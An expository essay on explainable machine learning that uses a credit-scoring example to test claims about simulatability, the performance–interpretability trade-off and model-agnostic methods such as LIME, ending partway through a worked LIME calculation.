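# Performance, interpretability and prediction: can one model-agnostic explanation method let users predict a model?

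## The accepted view of explanations, and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to the people who rely on them. A model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. In credit scoring, for example, a learning algorithm fits a model to a lender's records of old loans, which include facts about each borrower and whether they repaid. The model then estimates each new applicant's probability of default.

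Consider a loan officer who works with such a model. Her applicant has a debt ratio of 45 per cent, two late payments and four accounts in good standing. The model estimates his chance of default at 31 per cent, above the bank's limit of 25, so the recommendation is to refuse the loan. She can follow the recommendation or override it, and either way she has to explain her decision to the applicant. The estimate alone doesn't help her decide or explain. An explanation of the model should let her tell him what counted against him, work out what the recommendation would have been if he had paid off a credit card, anticipate the recommendation for the next applicant, and notice when the model is probably wrong.

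The accepted view of how explanations do all this comes down to three claims:

1. A good explanation lets users predict what the model will do, and so earns their trust.
2. Performance and interpretability pull against each other: the models that do best are the hardest for a person to follow.
3. A model-agnostic method, which needs only a model's inputs and outputs, escapes the conflict because it leaves the model as it is, and one such method can serve every model.

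The claims depend on one another. If simple models performed as well as complex ones, the bank could buy a simple one and would have little use for a method that explains complex ones. And such a method is worth having only if its explanations let the officer predict the model.

### Models and explanations

Performance is how well a model does its task on data it has not seen. For a yes-or-no outcome such as loan default, the usual measures are accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of cases the model gets right, and AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. For a quantity such as the amount a bank will lose, researchers mostly report R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for.

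An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its computation. One example is a short decision tree that a bank uses to refuse applicants whose debt ratio is above 40 per cent and who have more than one late payment. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American scoring company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the applicant's features into a probability, and cites interpretability as a reason. A black-box model is one whose computation a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex, as in a neural network with millions of weights, or because someone hides it, as when a vendor sells a bank only the scores. A model's type does not determine whether it is interpretable, since, as Lipton points out, a linear model with enough features or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow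 than a compact neural network.

A post hoc explanation is a description of a trained model's behaviour, produced after training and separate from the model. It is model-agnostic if the method behind it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The bank could apply such a method even to the vendor's hidden model, by changing the applicant's debt ratio, resubmitting the file and seeing how the score changes. LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods of this kind, usually produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For the applicant above, it might give +12 points for debt ratio, +6 for late payments and −4 for accounts in good standing. Adding these to an average applicant's score of 17 gives a score of 31.

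That sum would describe the whole model if the model were additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Many models also contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A high debt ratio might matter a lot for someone who has paid late but hardly at all for someone who never has.

Authors do not agree on these terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, calls interpretability an "ill-defined concept". *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) recounts that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose computations people can understand directly, and regards post hoc explanations as potentially misleading approximations. Others define the distinction differently, and Hase and Bansal do not make one. The usage that keeps the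 three claims separate is close to Rudin's. In this usage, "interpretable" describes a model that a person can follow, "explanation" describes what a post hoc method produces, and "explainable" is used only in the name of the field and in other people's titles. Without that distinction, the claim that a black box can be explained becomes the claim that it is interpretable, and the conflict between performance and interpretability disappears by definition.

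### Where the three claims come from

The idea that understanding a model means being able to predict its output has two sources, which differ slightly. Lipton considered a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He called this property of the model simulatability, and it does not involve explanations. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulation into a test for explanations from any source, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. They defined interpretability more broadly, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and listed simulation as only one of several possible experiments.

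Later authors moved prediction into the definition. Puiutta and Veith's survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), quotes an earlier paper by Kim and colleagues, in which a method is interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict" its result. The survey's own definition requires explanations that non-experts can understand and that "ultimately" enable them to predict the model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes simulatability as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, while *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, from the same month, keeps Lipton's sense of a person inspecting the whole model and calculating its output. A short decision tree is simulatable in both senses, but a neural network with an excellent explanation could be simulatable only in the newer one. The first claim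 needs the newer sense, so simulatability is best taken as how well an observer can predict a model's output on new inputs.

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) takes as a premise that a user's trust depends directly on how far she can "understand and predict the model's behavior". The paper does not test the claim.

The idea that performance and interpretability conflict is older than its best-known picture, which comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In August 2016 the agency invited proposals for a four-year programme. In its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), it asserted an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning often the most accurate method and the least explainable, and decision trees the most explainable but less accurate. The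 next day the programme's manager showed bidders a chart of this idea. The chart, in Gunning's slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), plots families of learning techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability, with neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

The chart plots no measurements. The slides mark explainability as "notional", and *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) uses the same word in its reprint of the chart. It also softens the surrounding text, changing "there is an inherent tension" to "there seems to be" one. DARPA used the chart to show bidders that it wanted more explainable techniques that still perform well, not to state a law of nature. As evidence for the second claim, the chart rests only on the experience of the people who drew it, which may be considerable but which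 a reader cannot check.

DARPA named three strategies, one of which was to experiment on any model as a black box and infer an approximate, explainable model from the results. As an example, it cited the paper that introduced LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). *Why Should I Trust You?* argues that an explainer should be able to explain any model, including models that nobody has built yet. In a position paper the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues argued more generally that requiring a model to be understandable restricts it, so a developer should choose whichever model performs best and explain it separately. This claim later became a slogan, but they had qualified it. They expected different users to need different kinds of explanation of the same model, and they conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

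By 2020, Puiutta and Veith could present nearly all of this view as background. In their account, people will not use a system they do not trust, and will not trust one that is not transparent. Powerful models are opaque, but post hoc methods, which are usually model-agnostic, can explain them while keeping the original model's accuracy. But they added that satisfying and simple explanations are harder to get with these methods.

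The view is still stated as if it needed no argument. In *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (October 2026) set out to predict which Open University students would fail or drop out. Their system treats each student as a bag of records, such as test results and clicks on course pages, and a program that learns by trial and reward picks the records a classifier will use. They take their definition of interpretability from Puiutta and Veith, including the part about prediction. They then state, without citation, that "for any predictive modeling technique" there is a "fundamental trade-off" between performance and the quality of explanation. In the next paragraph they describe a paper that two of them wrote with other colleagues, in which a record-picking method that is interpretable by design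 performed as well as their baseline. That result fits badly with a claim about "any" technique, though one case does not refute a general tendency.

### Simulation, fidelity and faithfulness

A researcher can test whether an explanation helps the loan officer predict the model. In forward simulation, the officer studies explanations of some applicants and then says what the model will recommend for others. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed showing the explanation together with the input it explains, but Hase and Bansal point out that many explanations reveal the output. If an attribution adds up to 31 per cent, the officer has nothing left to predict.

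In counterfactual simulation, the officer sees one applicant's file and the model's recommendation, then predicts the recommendation for a changed version of that file, say with one late payment instead of two. This task has also changed since 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim asked people what they would have to change to get a desired output, which is the question a refused applicant asks. Hase and Bansal made the change themselves and asked people to predict the result, because that is easier to run at scale.

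Either test needs a comparison, since an experienced officer will guess many recommendations with no explanation at all. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study of question-answering models, puts the comparison in symbols that fit the loan case equally well. Let x be the applicant's file, y = M(x) the model's output, x′ the changed file and e the explanation of y. An observer P predicts the output for x′ twice:

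- without the explanation: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)
- with the explanation: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The explanation has helped to the extent that ŷ₂ matches the true output M(x′) more often than ŷ₁ does.

Researchers can also test an explanation without people, by using the explanation itself to predict the model's outputs. Fidelity is how closely these predictions match the actual outputs. Suppose a post hoc method sums up the credit model as the rule "refuse applicants from these six postcodes". If the rule and the model agree on 950 of 1,000 applicants, the rule's fidelity is 95 per cent.

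Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what actually drives the output, and the postcode rule may have none. The model may not use the postcode at all but rely on income, in which case the rule succeeds only because poorer applicants live in those six districts. Ordinary files would hardly ever expose the error, but a counterfactual question would. If the postcode changed and the income stayed the same, the rule would predict a new recommendation, but the model would give the old one. Conversely, "Income matters most" may be perfectly faithful and still leave the officer unable to predict a single borderline case.

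Not everyone distinguishes faithfulness from fidelity. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" if it matches the model's behaviour near the input being explained, which is fidelity measured over a small neighbourhood.

### Prediction, understanding and trust

The first claim assumes that explanation leads to prediction, and prediction to trust. Hase and Bansal state part of this explicitly when they say that being able to predict a model indicates that a person understands why it produces its outputs. Prediction may indicate understanding, but it does not guarantee it. An officer who has watched the screen for a month may know that two late payments nearly always mean refusal, and predict well, with no idea how the model weighs them or why. She might also understand exactly how a scorecard with 300 entries works, yet be unable to predict its result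 because she can't add it up in her head.

Even a faithful explanation may not produce understanding. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, notes that people need explanations to be selective, so an explanation that suits them cannot reflect the model perfectly. *XALIGN* (2026), a study in which domain experts interpret explanations of a model on real data, holds that faithfulness is necessary but does not guarantee that a person can act on the explanation.

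Doshi-Velez and Kim list trust beside fairness, privacy and reliability as one of several separate goals that interpretability might help to check. They also note that people rely on aircraft collision avoidance systems without any explanation, because long study and use have shown that the systems work. Lipton asks what trust means. If it is confidence that a model performs well, accuracy figures should be enough and explanations add nothing. If it is a feeling of ease, an explanation could produce it while telling the user nothing true. Lipton warns that developers who aim to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He also considers a more demanding sense, in which a person is comfortable handing over control, so it matters which cases the model gets right as well as how many.

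In DARPA's plan for evaluating its programme, Gunning listed user satisfaction, the user's mental model, task performance and trust as separate measurements, and put the question "What will it do?" under the mental model. He wanted to measure "appropriate" trust, and a good explanation can make trust more appropriate by lowering it. For example, an officer who learns that the model marks down everyone from one district can predict the model better and has good reason to rely on it less.

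The bank needs appropriate reliance from the officer, which means that she follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Simulation does not test for this, because Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the person must reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". An officer could get full marks by predicting every mistake the model makes without recognising any of them as mistakes. To override the model well, she also needs some knowledge of whether the applicant will repay, which an explanation of the model includes only by accident.

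## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

There is a short mathematical argument for the second claim, that performance and interpretability trade off against each other, but there is also an argument that in practice an interpretable model is often as accurate as a less interpretable one.

### The best possible model and the learned model

The bank has fewer models to choose from if it insists on an interpretable one. Let H be the set of all models it might use, including large neural networks, and let G be the part of H that a person can follow. Let R(f) be the share of future applicants that a model f would get wrong. If f* has the lowest error in H and g* has the lowest error in G, then R(g*) ≥ R(f*), because g* is also in H. The best interpretable model can therefore match the best model overall but can't beat it. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that in practice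 accurate prediction generally requires complex methods.

*Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) makes the same comparison in terms of profit. A firm choosing which customers to target can use a black-box policy or one that fits into a short sentence. The cost of explanation is the profit from the best black-box policy minus the profit from the best comprehensible one. Adding a second clause to the sentence increases profit but makes the policy harder to follow.

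But nobody ever has f* or g*. The bank has some thousands of old loans, and a learning algorithm picks whichever model fits those. Call the learned models f̂ and ĝ. The difference between their errors is

R(ĝ) − R(f̂) = [R(g*) − R(f*)] − {[R(f̂) − R(f*)] − [R(ĝ) − R(g*)]}

The term before the curly bracket is the error that the restriction adds, and it is never negative. The term inside the bracket is the error that the restriction avoids. A large class contains many models that fit the old loans by chance, so the model the algorithm picks usually falls further short of the best in its class than it would in a small class. Suppose the best complex model would get 18 per cent of applicants wrong and the best simple one 20 per cent. From 800 loans, the algorithm might learn a complex model with an error of 23 per cent and a simple one with an error of 21 per cent, so the simple model would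 be more accurate. From 800,000 loans, both would come close to their best, and the complex model would be more accurate by about two percentage points.

The two arguments are compatible because one compares the best possible models and the other compares the models that people actually get. In 2020, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy treated interpretability as a given restriction on which models an algorithm may choose, without trying to define the term. They showed that enforcing this restriction can raise the error or leave it unchanged, depending on the data.

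Cynthia Rudin gives a reason to expect that requiring a model to be interpretable sacrifices little accuracy. A Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class that perform almost as well as the best one on the same data, say within one percentage point. (Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.) Loan data probably have a large Rashomon set, because repayment depends a good deal on later events, such as a redundancy or a divorce, that no application form records. Every model's accuracy is therefore well short of perfect, and a great many models are about equally accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that where no algorithm dominates, the Rashomon set is probably large enough to include an interpretable model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr later proposed measuring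 the set's size with the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in the class that belong to the set, which an analyst could estimate before searching for a simple model.

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reply that Rudin gives no independent reason to believe that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. They add that a decision tree large enough to make all the fine distinctions a task needs is no longer readable. Even if a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is sure to do it in reasonable time on a large problem. These objections count against the claim that a good simple model exists in every domain, but how often one exists in domains like lending still has to be measured.

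Rudin has other arguments for interpretable models that don't depend on Rashomon sets. One is that analysts can improve the performance of simple models by studying the data and building better features. For example, a model that receives the debt ratio doesn't have to learn to divide debts by income. Another is that some models are black boxes only because they are secret. Publishing such a model would not reduce its accuracy. Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict rearrest, is proprietary but not complicated. She adds that vendors have an incentive to complicate their models, because competitors could easily reconstruct simple ones.

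### Additive models against black boxes

For tabular data, meaning rows and columns like the bank's loan records, simple models have a good history. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recalls that the statistician David Hand found them often achieving over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex models on a standard collection of datasets. The strongest interpretable candidates today are generalized additive models, or GAMs. *InterpretML* (2019) gives the form of one of them, the explainable boosting machine (EBM):

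g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and g converts the prediction to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is the log-odds. An EBM builds its curves from many small decision trees. The algorithm fits a tree to one feature at a time and cycles through the features thousands of times, with each tree correcting a little of the remaining error. It then adds up each feature's trees to get that feature's curve.

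To work out the model's prediction, a person looks up each of the applicant's values on the matching curve and adds the results to a constant. Suppose the constant is −1.6, which on its own corresponds to a 17 per cent chance of default. A debt ratio of 45 per cent adds 0.7, two late payments add 0.4 and four accounts in good standing subtract 0.3. The sum is −0.8, or a 31 per cent chance of default. If the applicant paid off a card and his debt ratio fell to 30 per cent, the officer would read the new value off the same curve. If it were +0.1, the sum would be −1.4 and the chance of default 20 per cent, below the bank's limit of 25 per cent. Her answer would be exact because the model calculates its prediction from the same curves.

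An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, which software draws as heat maps. Twenty features make 190 possible pairs, so the algorithm looks for the few that matter. The model cannot represent effects that depend on three or more features at once.

The largest direct test of such models against black boxes is *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets. The researchers searched widely for good settings for every model, which took 68,500 runs, or about 245 for each pairing of model and dataset. The search matters because, as Rudin complains, authors tend to tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. They had reached a similar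 result in an earlier study of five GAMs, six other models and twelve datasets, a summary of which was published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their conclusion means that black boxes are not the only models that can be accurate, but it is consistent with a black box being slightly more accurate most of the time.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* supports the same conclusion with a much larger and messier body of evidence. It reviews 143 papers that tried both kinds of model on real data, covering 430 datasets, and finds no consistent winner, though neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets. Dividing a model's error into the part that comes from restricting its form and the part that comes from estimating it with limited data predicts this pattern.

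Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp used a much stricter idea of interpretability. Their white-box models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions with at most seven elements, a limit they took from research on short-term memory. Their black boxes were random forests (which average many trees), neural networks with one hidden layer, support vector machines, and any tree, rule list or regression with more than fifty elements. The best black box beat the best white box on 62 of 90 yes-or-no classification datasets. The gap was small on most datasets, but the black box was far ahead on a few and the white box was far ahead on a few others. Black boxes gained most where no straight line could separate the two outcomes and least where much of the data was noise.

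*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for managers by the same researchers, reports that a white-box model "could be used without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70 per cent of the datasets. Yet the black box was more accurate on 62 of the 90 datasets, or 69 per cent. The two statements agree only if "without sacrificing accuracy" means losing very little, and even a small loss may matter to a bank with a million borrowers.

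The researchers also trained white boxes to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. On average, the copies were slightly more accurate than white boxes trained on the outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some noise. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* found the opposite, that learning the comprehensible policy directly earned more profit. This may be because that study searched for the optimal policy within the comprehensible class, which leaves a copy little to improve on, while the usual algorithms for trees and rules use shortcuts and can miss good models.

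A third design ranks all the models on one scale of interpretability. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. They fitted three versions of each type of model, one with few parameters, one with many and one tuned, and tested them on a random half of the days. They ranked the models first by type, using an existing scale, and then by number of parameters within each type. Among the intrinsically interpretable models, those ranked as more interpretable predicted significantly worse. They found no such relationship among the black boxes. So a trade-off can exist in only part of the range, and a bank that has already accepted a black box may gain no accuracy from a more opaque one. But the study used one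 kind of data, and its ranking puts type before size, so a linear model with a thousand features counts as easier to interpret than the smallest model of a lower-ranked type.

GAMs clearly lose to unrestricted models on datasets that seem to contain interactions among three or more features. *NODE-GAM* (2021) tested additive models on six datasets with more than half a million rows each. An unrestricted neural model beat every GAM, including those with pairwise terms, by a wide margin on Higgs (simulated particle collisions) and Year (dating a song from its sound). The paper attributes both results to such interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise links GAMs' loss of accuracy to data where high-order interactions dominate. Lending data may have few of these interactions, partly because features like the debt ratio already combine the raw facts.

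An accurate additive model has a weakness as an account of the world, because equally accurate models can differ from it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) trained nine GAM algorithms on the same intensive-care data and found that they produced visibly different curves, even between two that both used boosted trees. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) shows the same for forecasts of bicycle hire, where GAMs that look quite different predict about equally well. A large Rashomon set makes a readable model easier to find, but it also contains several readable models that disagree. The officer could tell the applicant exactly how the bank's model scored his late payments, and another bank with an equally accurate model could truthfully tell him something else.

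### Tabular foundation models

Whether interpretable models give up accuracy depends on which black-box models they are compared with. In 2019, *InterpretML* presented the EBM as comparable to the state of the art, which was then random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In 2021, Rudin and her colleagues could still write in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data, but black-box models have improved a good deal since then.

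The best record of how much accuracy interpretable models give up is TabArena, a public leaderboard open to new models. It rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a random forest with default settings scores 1,000 and that a 400-point lead means an expected win in about 91 per cent of comparisons. In the original results, *TabArena* (2025) gave the EBM 1,292 after tuning it and averaging several versions. With the same treatment, LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, scored 1,532, and RealMLP, a neural network, scored 1,569. The EBM was comfortably ahead of the default random forest, so a study that used only that forest as its black box would have found no trade-off. But the EBM's 240-point deficit against LightGBM implies that it loses about four in five of their comparisons.

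Elo scores reflect how often a method wins, but not by how much. TabArena also reports the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a given method's error. This was 14.4 per cent for the EBM and 8.3 per cent for LightGBM, which puts the EBM's error very roughly 7 per cent above LightGBM's. If LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.900 on the bank's loans, the EBM might reach 0.893. Many banks would accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for a model their staff can read.

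The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are networks that developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. The bank supplies its old loans with their outcomes, together with the new applications, and the network outputs predictions without further training. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page that tracks benchmarks, dates the breakthrough to 2025, when TabPFN v2 took 2.8 seconds to beat combinations of older models that had been tuned for four hours, on tables of up to 10,000 rows. These networks are unusual black boxes because any lending rule forms only when the network processes the bank's table. Even someone who could read the weights would not find the rule there, since the weights contain nothing about the bank's borrowers.

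By the end of October 2026, foundation models held all the top places. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives TabArena's ratings for 99 methods on its 51 datasets. Kumo-Tabular, which NVIDIA (2026) had released a month earlier, leads with 1,957, followed by LimiX-2 with 1,948. TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859, and LightGBM, again tuned and averaged, has 1,410. An Elo rating depends on the opposition, so LightGBM's fall from 1,532 doesn't mean that it got worse, and the EBM's 2025 rating isn't directly comparable with Kumo-Tabular's. But LightGBM appears in both tables, so it can link them. Kumo-Tabular's lead over LightGBM implies a win about 96 times in 100, and LightGBM's average error is roughly 15 per cent higher. Combined with the 2025 figures, this puts the EBM's error a fifth to a quarter above Kumo-Tabular's. Where Kumo-Tabular reached an AUC of 0.900, the EBM might reach 0.88. The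 estimate is crude, because it chains averages from two tables with different competitors, but the gap is several times the one between the EBM and LightGBM.

Simpler models lose more accuracy, though not on every dataset. Cheng and colleagues also report ratings from BeyondArena, a suite of 142 datasets. On its regression tasks, where the model predicts a quantity, linear models finish about 700 points behind Kumo-Tabular even after tuning and averaging. On classification tasks they are about 460 points behind, roughly level with random forests. Their average rank there is about 29th of 41, but they rank near the top on some datasets, so a weighted sum is enough for some tables. The industry-analysis site AIMultiple found a similar pattern in October 2026. On small tables of numbers, logistic regression had an average AUC of 91.2 per cent against 93.7 for LimiX-2, but it dropped to 77.5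 on small tables that mix numbers with other kinds of feature.

The advantage of foundation models also varies by field. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models were the strongest family overall, but boosted trees and tuned neural networks were highly competitive and often did better when training resources or prediction time was limited. The advantage also does not extend to general-purpose language models. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Czarnecki, 2026) tested a leading language model by putting whole tables into its prompt and allowing it no tools. Its accuracy fell as the number of features grew, unlike that of the eight other methods tested.

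On tabular data, the second claim is therefore better supported in late 2026 than it was in 2021. Additive models usually give up a modest amount of accuracy, and on some datasets they give up none. But the best black boxes and the best interpretable models no longer perform about the same.

### Images and text

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her colleagues extend their case to images, listing several interpretable networks that they say give up no accuracy even on the hardest vision benchmarks. Crook and colleagues are sceptical on historical grounds. For decades, researchers in vision and language wrote features by hand or derived simple ones by general-purpose methods, and neither approach worked well enough. Performance rose when deep networks began to learn their own features from pixels and words. People recognise faces easily but can't describe what they look for in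 terms of pixels, and even if they could, there might be too many features to write down. Crook and colleagues infer that some domains contain patterns too complex for any simple model to use. The earlier failures don't prove this, but they lasted decades, and no one has yet found a feature for recognising faces that is as simple as a debt ratio.

The main attempt to have both is the concept-based model, which routes its prediction through ideas that people have names for. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the standard design, the concept bottleneck model, with an example from knee X-rays. One part of the network estimates clinical signs such as the width of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs. Another part grades the severity of the disease from those estimates alone. Training minimises

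(error in the grade) + λ × (error in the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. A doctor can read the estimates, correct a wrong one and see the grade change. This requires people to label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. Other versions let the network find its own concepts, and then users have to work out what those mean.

The most common flaw is leakage. The estimate for "joint space" can carry information about the image that is unrelated to joint space but helps predict the grade. The model then performs well and looks interpretable, but its prediction depends on something the doctor can't see. In one experiment that Sinha and Zhang cite, researchers covered the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still gave a value for it. Several proposed repairs add unnamed concepts, or a side channel that carries information straight from the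 image to the prediction. These can reduce leakage, but they do so by letting part of the computation bypass the concepts that people understand. None of the ten designs the survey compares avoids all six weaknesses it lists. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept-based model has avoided the trade-off, unless one also shows that the accuracy came through the concepts.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability in text models. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining parts form a circuit,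 and a smaller circuit is easier for a person to trace. In a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but reduced the model's general capability. With a larger network, both could improve together. The researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in the language models that people use.

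### What to hold fixed, and what to measure

Development time, like size, affects the trade-off. Crook and colleagues think both sides of the debate frame it badly by treating performance and explainability as the only two quantities involved. They argue that raising one lowers the other when development time is fixed, but that more time can improve both. They criticize Rudin in particular for allowing the builders of interpretable models many rounds of work on their features without asking what the same effort could achieve in explaining a black box.

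*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting quantities. Methods that search for the sparsest possible model took significantly longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". But black boxes can be slow too. In the 2025 TabArena results, tuning and training took about three times as long for an EBM as for LightGBM, and about a fifth as long as for RealMLP.

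A harder problem is that interpretability has no agreed measure. Nearly everyone can accept AUC as a measure of accuracy, but the measure of interpretability changes from study to study, and the conclusion can change with it. Kruschel and colleagues count an additive model with twenty curves as fully interpretable, but it far exceeds the INSEAD limit of seven parts. A decision tree with 300 leaves is a black box under the INSEAD rule, but the bicycle study's scale gives it the same rank as any other tree. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measure how few features a model uses, how few interactions it has, and how few features have an effect that changes direction. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, holds that it is unclear what interpretability is and studies simple models to find out, though even this is difficult.

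These measures all describe the model and leave out the person reading the explanation. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) note that a rule about "character" explains nothing to an applicant who doesn't know what the bank means by it. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. They then kept the five best-rated of the ten most predictive features, and the resulting models stayed accurate. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users understand the new explanations better.

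*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. This definition is very close to simulatability, and a researcher could test it to find out whether twenty curves are easier to use than a large tree. The test would take far more work than counting leaves, since it needs a group of people for every model on the plot. Herm and colleagues and Bell and colleagues have shown models to users, but the large benchmarks rely on counts, rankings or the researchers' own reading of the plots.

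## How model-agnostic methods work, and the argument for using one everywhere

If the third claim is right, the bank need not care how much accuracy interpretable models give up. It can license whichever black box does best and let a model-agnostic method explain it. What the loan officer gains from the explanation depends on what the method computes, and the easiest way to see that is to run the main methods by hand on a very small model:

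f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the other, so only four inputs are possible.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The average output is 0. Because the last term of the formula is an interaction, flipping x1 from 1 to −1 lowers the output by 6 when x2 is 1 but raises it by 2 when x2 is −1.

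The input to explain is (1, 1), where the model outputs 4. A user who wants to predict the model might ask what would happen if only x1 changed. The output would fall by 6, to −2.

### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates the model near one input with a linear model that a person can read. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

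1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many variants by switching parts of the input off at random. In a text it removes words, and in an image it greys out patches of similar pixels.
2. Query the model on every variant and record the outputs.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows.
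4. Fit a linear model g to the weighted outputs, using at most K features.

The last step looks for the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

Ribeiro and colleagues keep g short by first selecting K features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. In 2016, a laptop using 5,000 variants took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest. It took about ten minutes for a large image network.

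In the two-feature example, switching a feature off means setting it to −1. Suppose first that all four points get equal weight. The best linear fit is then g = x1 + x2. At (1, 1) it gives 2, which is half the true output. Switching x1 off changes x1 from 1 to −1, so g predicts a fall of 2 instead of the true fall of 6.

Now suppose σ is so small that only (1, 1) and its two single flips count. The fit becomes g = −2 + 3·x1 + 3·x2, which is exact on all three points, so it correctly predicts the fall of 6. But it gives −8 at (−1, −1), where the model outputs 0.

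Other values of σ give slopes between these two. If a single flip has weight u, the formula for π gives the double flip weight u², and both slopes equal 3 − 4u/(1 + u), which is about 1.9 when σ = 2. So a feature's importance for the same prediction can be anywhere from 1 to 3, depending on σ, which the user probably never sees. A small σ is better for questions about small changes and worse for all other questions.

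A LIME coefficient also differs from a feature attribution such as "+12 points for debt ratio". Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that the coefficient is a slope. They convert it to a contribution by multiplying it by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the equal-weight fit above, each feature's contribution is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

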